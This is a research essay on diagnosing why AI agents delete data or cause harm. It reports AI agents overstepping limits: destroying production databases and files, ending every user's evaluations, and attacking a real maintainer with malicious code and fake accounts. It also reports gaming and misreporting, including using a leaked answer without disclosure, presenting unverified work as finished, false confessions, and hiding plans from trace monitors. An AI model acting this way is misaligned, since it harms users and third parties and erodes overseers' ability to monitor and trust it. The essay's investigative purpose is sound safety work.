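To test whether agents misjudge harm, researchers have to change how much an agent could destroy while keeping everything else the same. Ji and colleagues came fairly close by rewording requests so that the same operations seemed to affect either a contained system or a shared one. The odds that agents went ahead were only about 1.07 times as high when the system seemed contained. A moderate effect would be a factor of 2.

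This behavior could come from indifference to the stakes or from always putting the probability of harm near zero. To tell which, the experimenter would have to convince the agent that a mistake was likely and then change the size of the loss.

*PropensityBench* (2025) changed the names of harmful tools to test whether models avoid them because they understand the consequences or only because the names sound dangerous. A hypothetical tool that erases customer records could be called `wipe_customer_records` in one version of a task and `refresh_table` in another, with the same description of what it does. An agent that avoided the tool because of the loss would treat both versions alike. The benchmark also put models under pressure meant to resemble real incentives to disregard safety guidelines. Under pressure, models became much more willing to choose the harmful option, and reliance on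 superficial cues such as names made this worse.

Command names may matter in real deletions too. `npm run db:push`, which may have emptied Lemkin's database, doesn't sound like a deletion. But `terraform destroy` clearly does, and Claude Code still ran it on DataTalks.Club's live platform. An agent that reacts only to alarming words would be making neither a stakes error nor a probability error in the usual sense, because it wouldn't be estimating the loss.

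OpenAI's test of accidental data destruction also leaves the cause unclear, because it measures whether a user's work survives but not whether the agent takes more care when the work is more valuable.

### AISI's replay of an unsanctioned attack

In October 2026, AISI published a study that changed the information a model had just before it did something harmful. The study was based on a deliberate attack, so its results are weak evidence of how often agents delete things by accident, but the same method could be used to study deletions.

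During a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it described the people involved as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this false belief caused the attack.

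The researchers cut off the session record just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and had it condensed into a summary, as a harness does when a conversation gets too long. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Starting from each edited summary, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

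With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But the additions didn't reduce how often it attacked, and even with all 16, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If the false belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have stopped the attack. The model's answers suggest that the additions did correct it, at least when somebody asked. While working on the task, however, Mythos 5 often went back to saying that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. For example, it took the project's `CLAUDE.md` file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers routinely use such files. It is therefore unclear from the replay whether the model knew the maintainer was real and attacked anyway, or believed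 one thing when answering questions and another while pursuing its goal.

Five other models attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. The rest of the attacks may have involved no estimate of harm, though a model can consider harm without writing it down.

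The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* notes that AISI studied only cybersecurity tests, so the same flawed reasoning may not appear elsewhere. In a hacking test, the model's assigned job is to attack somebody, and it has reason to expect that its targets are fake. Mythos 5 needed the attack to succeed at its task, so it had a motive to explain away evidence that the targets were real. A coding agent that accidentally deletes a home directory gains nothing by it. The agent that deleted Sebastien Guillemot's files would almost certainly have stopped if its context had included the fact that the variable `target` still pointed to his home directory.

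The PocketOS and Kiro deletions are closer to AISI's case, because the agents reportedly chose deletion to solve a problem. An agent in that position might also find reasons to believe that only staging is at risk. A replay could show whether it would keep believing this after reading that the disk held production data.

The replay shows that a model can give the right answer about the harm and still act as though it had never considered the question. Researchers therefore have to infer the estimates that guide an agent's behaviour from what it does when the facts change, because asking it how much a database is worth, or how likely a mistake is, doesn't reveal them.

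### An experiment that would separate the errors

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and finds a database called `orders_old`. Deleting it would finish the job, and asking the user would take about $5 worth of time. The experimenter independently varies three things: the chance that someone still needs the database, what losing it would cost, and whether the user has forbidden deletions.

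The chance that someone still needs the database could be 1 in 100,000, because its owner has approved its removal and no program has read it for years, or 50%, because a program that may belong to a current customer read it this morning. The database could contain a report that costs $2 to regenerate or the only copy of payment records worth $100,000. If the chance is 50% and the database contains the payment records, the expected loss from deleting it is $50,000, so the agent should ask first. In the other three combinations, the expected loss is $1 or less, and deleting the database is reasonable if nobody has forbidden it.

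An agent that deletes the database in the dangerous combination has made a mistake, but we don't yet know which one. It may have overlooked the signs that someone needs the data, or it may have failed to appreciate what the data is worth. The experimenter can find out by stating one of these facts outright in the prompt, so that the agent no longer has to work it out. An agent with a single error should then behave as follows:

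| What the prompt states | Agent making a probability error | Agent making a stakes error | Agent that does not weigh the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| There is a 50% chance that someone needs the data | Asks | Deletes | Deletes |
| Losing the data would cost $100,000 | Deletes | Asks | Deletes |
| Both facts | Asks | Asks | Deletes |

An agent with both errors would ask only in the last row. One that deletes even then might be weighing the risk but greatly overestimating the harm of stopping. The experimenter could check this by comparing runs in which the user is online and replies within seconds with runs in which the user is away until morning. An agent that overestimates the harm of waiting should ask more often when the user can answer quickly, while an agent that doesn't weigh risk against delay at all should behave the same in both.

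The effect of a prohibition is easiest to see when the expected loss is trivial. An agent told "don't delete anything until I'm back" should wait even if the database holds only a $2 report. If it deletes just as often as it did without the order, it has either discounted the order or misread it. Another version of the test could name the database, as in "don't delete `orders_old`". If this stops the agent, it had probably read the general order too narrowly. If it still deletes the database with the order plainly in its context, it has discounted the instruction. The prompt in these runs should state the chance of loss and the value of the data, because the agent might otherwise infer from the order that the data is valuable and hold back for that reason.

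The main experiment would use two values each for the chance, the loss and the prohibition, and four versions of the prompt, for a total of 32 combinations. With 100 runs of each, it would need 3,200 runs per model. That is manageable, since Järviniemi and colleagues averaged about 26,000 samples per model when they varied their 12 features, although long coding sessions cost more to run than short scenarios about email.

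In Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios, the models hardly ever misbehaved, so the researchers had to adjust the scenarios until the models did. Tests of deletions would probably need similar adjustments, which could bias the results. If an experimenter keeps rewriting the task until an agent deletes the $100,000 database, and only then tries the $2 version, the deletion rate may change simply because the first wording was unusually good at producing deletions. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by trying out their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

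Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. An agent that suspects the database is fake may delete it because nothing real is at stake, or be unusually careful because it thinks someone is grading it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. They also think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better than earlier Claude models partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

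A test's setting would be more convincing if the test started from a real session. PocketOS or Cursor could take the record of 24 April 2026, cut it off just before the agent sent `volumeDelete`, and add a line saying that the volume also held the production database. A simulator would answer the agent's requests, so no real data could be lost. If the agent then stopped to ask, this would be much better evidence of a probability error than anything now public about the case. If it sent the request anyway, its belief that only staging was at risk could not fully explain the original deletion.

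## What confessions and reasoning traces can prove

Nobody has published a replay of the PocketOS deletion, so the best-known explanation is still the agent's own. When Jer Crane demanded to know why it had deleted his database, the agent wrote that it had "guessed". Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Gemini CLI's described its own "gross incompetence". Landymore warns in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's account is "not wholly reliable" because it relies on the agent's self-diagnosis.

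### How an agent comes to confess

Each agent was responding to a user who had just found his data missing. Lemkin asked Replit's agent whether it had deleted the database, Gupta asked Gemini CLI to undo the move, and Crane asked his agent to explain itself.

When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model receives the conversation so far, including its instructions, the commands it ran and their output. It can write a convincing explanation from that text alone, as could an engineer who had never seen the agent work. If the log contains a command that emptied a database and the user is furious, the model is likely to apologize and list the rules it broke, regardless of why it ran the command.

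Agents also confess to things that didn't happen. Gemini CLI's agent confessed to destroying files that Gupta later found. Replit's agent said it had made recovery impossible, but Lemkin's rollback worked shortly afterward.

Some statements in the PocketOS confession deserve more trust than others. Crane could check "I didn't verify" against the log of the agent's commands, but a log doesn't record beliefs, so he couldn't check "I guessed" the same way. The confession also supports two different diagnoses. Guessing that only staging was at risk would be a probability error, but "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it," taken literally, suggests that the agent made no estimate at all.

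### Accepting blame for nothing

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when someone blames them for a fault they didn't cause. In each of 365 tasks, the agent started with correct work, and then a message blamed that work for a later problem. The files contained evidence in the agent's favour, but the agent couldn't access the facts that would settle the question. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

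The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent recognised that removing the certificate's settings would cut off secure access to the site, then removed them anyway. Weaker models tended to accept the blame before doing damage, while stronger ones often did damage after finding the evidence that supported their work.

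The agents at Replit and PocketOS did run the commands they were blamed for. But an agent that accepts blame for a fault it didn't cause will probably also accept a motive it didn't have if the user's question suggests one.

The risk of a false confession varies a lot between models. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how often models admitted to habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such habits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, because most language models occasionally invent a citation.

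How much a confession should change our minds depends on how often the agent would write the same confession if it were false. Suppose we think the agent is equally likely to have held a false belief about its target or to have not cared about the data. If, when accused, it writes "I guessed" 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, reading "I guessed" raises the probability of a false belief only from 50% to 53%.

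### What models can report about themselves

A model may still have some information about why it acted. As it works through a conversation, it caches some of its intermediate results, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that later answers can draw on them. An agent asked about a deletion might therefore have some access to its internal state from when it wrote the command, unless the harness has since replaced that part of the conversation with a summary.

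In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested this kind of access. He recorded a model's internal activity when it read a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing dust. He then added that pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. To pass, the model had to report the thought before mentioning the word, and it had to identify the thought correctly.

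With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time. In 100 trials where Lindsey had injected nothing, it never claimed to notice a thought. In this test, then, a "yes" from the model was good evidence of an injected thought, but a "no" was poor evidence that there wasn't one. Lindsey had explained the experiment to the model first, though. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Users who ask an agent what went wrong usually ask a similarly open question.

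In another experiment, closer to a confession, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model replied that the word was an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity before the forced answer, it replied that the word was intentional. Its reply therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text, but the intention it reported was one Lindsey had planted.

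Later work supports a limited ability of this kind. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's internal states without changing the visible text, so the model couldn't detect the change by rereading. It concluded that the model's reports do contain some information about those states. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. It also raises the concern that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. For example, an agent that always says "I acted too hastily" will often be right, but the statement gives us no information about a particular deletion.

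### Whether the trace drives the action

A reasoning trace written before a deletion has a clear advantage over a confession, because the model did not yet have a disaster to explain or an angry user to satisfy. But the trace can still leave out what led the model to delete the data.

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by putting a hint in the question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Project Ariadne* (2026) changed the reasoning itself. In one case, it forced an agent to start from the premise that humans aren't warming the climate, and the agent still reached almost the same answer. The original reasoning had apparently justified an answer the agent already had.

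Agents' commands seem to depend on their traces more than answers to the climate question do. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used tasks in which a lock made some commands forbidden. Replacing an agent's whole trace with a different one redirected its next action. Changing only the statements about the lock rarely did, so the action seems to have followed the trace's conclusion about what to do. The difference makes sense, since a model has been trained on many answers about climate change but must work out what to do next in an unfamiliar project.

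In the same tests, a model that didn't reason before acting could correctly report the state of the lock and still issue a forbidden command. Replit's agent may likewise have been able to state Lemkin's rule while breaking it.

The best evidence that an agent discounted an instruction is a trace in which it mentions the instruction and then dismisses it, as in "the user said not to touch the database, but resetting it will fix the tests". If the agent instead wrote "the freeze covers only code, so I can reset the database", it misread the instruction or talked itself into a convenient reading.

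In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) use the term "risk-acknowledged departure" for cases where a trace contains explicit language about risk and the model takes the forbidden action anyway. They search for these cases with ten text patterns, which miss many of them. The label also covers more than discounted instructions, because an agent can acknowledge a risk without mentioning any instruction.

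A trace with no mention of data loss is harder to interpret. The agent may have thought the data too unimportant to discuss, which is a stakes error, or it may not have estimated the loss at all. It may also have considered the loss without writing it down. *AM-Bench* (2026) scores traces with four yes-or-no questions about the agent's awareness and reasons. It treats a misaligned act with complete reasoning as a failure of values, but incomplete reasoning as a sign of either limited ability or an unfaithful trace. A user with a single incomplete trace also has difficulty telling which of the two it is.

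### GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its plans down

OpenAI measured how well a monitor model could detect destructive behaviour by reading only an agent's trace. The tasks were based on OpenAI's test of accidental data destruction, and the monitor had to judge whether the agent had mishandled the user's changes. The score multiplies the share of destructive runs the monitor catches by the share of harmless runs it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 80% and passes 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

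The monitor scored much better on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5 because Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. OpenAI says this means such behaviour was easier to observe, not necessarily more common. Suppose each model destroys something in 100 of 1,000 runs, but the plan appears in the traces of only 50 of GPT-5.5's destructive runs and 90 of Sol's. A monitor that reads only traces would make Sol look almost twice as destructive.

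This could also have inflated the increase in severe misbehaviour that OpenAI reported for Sol, because the monitor used to measure it also relied on traces. It probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because Sol also did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on the test of accidental data destruction, which measures whether the user's work survives.

An explicit plan can rule out a slip without showing which misjudgment led to the deletion. If Sol writes "I'll discard the existing changes and start clean", it meant to remove them, so the loss wasn't a slip like deleting the wrong `$HOME`. But Sol may have thought the changes were its own leftovers, which is a probability error, or that the user could easily redo them, which is a stakes error. We would need to see its reason for discarding them to know which error it made.

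Sol's openness also depended on the task. When its tools were broken, its traces often contained plans to be honest about the problem, but its final message could still present unverified work as finished, which a monitor that read only the trace would miss.

Models might also learn to write more acceptable traces. OpenAI tested this by giving Sol instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Sol followed them in 1.3% of traces about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Sol's rate is still low, which is a reason to trust traces for now.

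### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

Measuring a model's internal activity might reveal what its reasoning trace leaves out. Anthropic tried this on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026, and published the results in the model's system card.

One incident in the card resembles the deletions in this report. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model used a method that ended all similar evaluations for every user.

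Anthropic calls this reckless, but uses the word loosely for a model that appears to ignore stated or common-sense limits. Its usage doesn't imply that the model knew of the risk, as recklessness in the *Model Penal Code* does. The model may have given the warnings too little weight or believed that its command would affect only one evaluation. Anthropic's detailed examples of internal activity come from other incidents, so they can't show which explanation is correct here.

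For those other incidents, Anthropic examined features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers have matched to concepts. It often found that features for unsafe or forbidden actions were active while the model was doing something destructive or overeager, even when the reasoning trace gave no clear sign that the model recognized a problem.

In one case, the timing of this activity helped distinguish an accident from a choice. A model that wasn't allowed to see the answer to its task ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake. Features related to cheating became active after it saw the answer, and it then used the answer without disclosing that it had done so.

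Anthropic also cut off real sessions just before a destructive action and had the model continue from there, sometimes while strengthening or weakening one of its internal patterns. Strengthening patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model reason less and take destructive actions more often, while strengthening those associated with frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

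These results cast doubt on the claim by Replit's agent that it "panicked". If other models work the same way, an agent may be more likely to delete a database when its internal state resembles calm. The results don't disprove the explanation, because Replit's agent ran on older Claude models. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, also questions whether these patterns represent emotions. They may instead track aspects of the situation that happen to match human emotion words. She proposes checking whether the patterns also respond in the cases where Anthropic reported only other features.

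An active risk feature also doesn't show that the model weighed the risk. In one case, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model more likely to refuse, but in other settings, moderately strengthening similar features made misbehaviour more likely. Nor does an active feature show whether the model represents harm as likely (p) or the possible harm as large (L), since either could activate it.

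Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words could provide more specific evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a search that Mythos 5 abandoned after one step. The translations suggested that the model was acting as if it had almost run out of tokens, when it had 2.43 million left. A similar translation might reveal that an agent mistook a production database for a test copy. But Anthropic warns that these translations can contain invented details, and that they show which ideas a model is associating with its situation without showing which of them it is acting on.

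### Ranking the evidence

The command log is the most reliable evidence, followed by the reasoning trace written before the agent acted, then internal measurements, and finally the agent's confession.

| Evidence | Probability error | Stakes error | Discounted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command log | Skipped checks or misleading output suggest one | Rarely visible | Can show that the agent had the order, but not how it read it |
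| Trace before the act | May state the false belief | May call the loss minor | Strong evidence if it names the order and dismisses it |
| Internal measurements | May reveal a belief the trace omits | Hard to separate from the chance of harm | Rule-violation features suggest one |
| Confession | A lead to check | A lead to check | A lead to check |

A log records what an agent did, even when the agent's own account contradicts it. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which a model attempted a forbidden action and then refused the request in its final message. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, because the agents' logs were intact.

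Internal measurements rank third mainly because they are hard to interpret and because users of commercial models like Claude and GPT can't make them. Better tools could make these measurements more useful than traces.

A confession can still be useful if the user tests it. Crane could have saved the log and any reasoning trace, then questioned copies of the session. He could have asked one copy neutrally which checks it had made before the deletion, and accused another of ignoring a warning that never existed. If the second copy apologised, he would have had little reason to believe the agent's confession that it had guessed.
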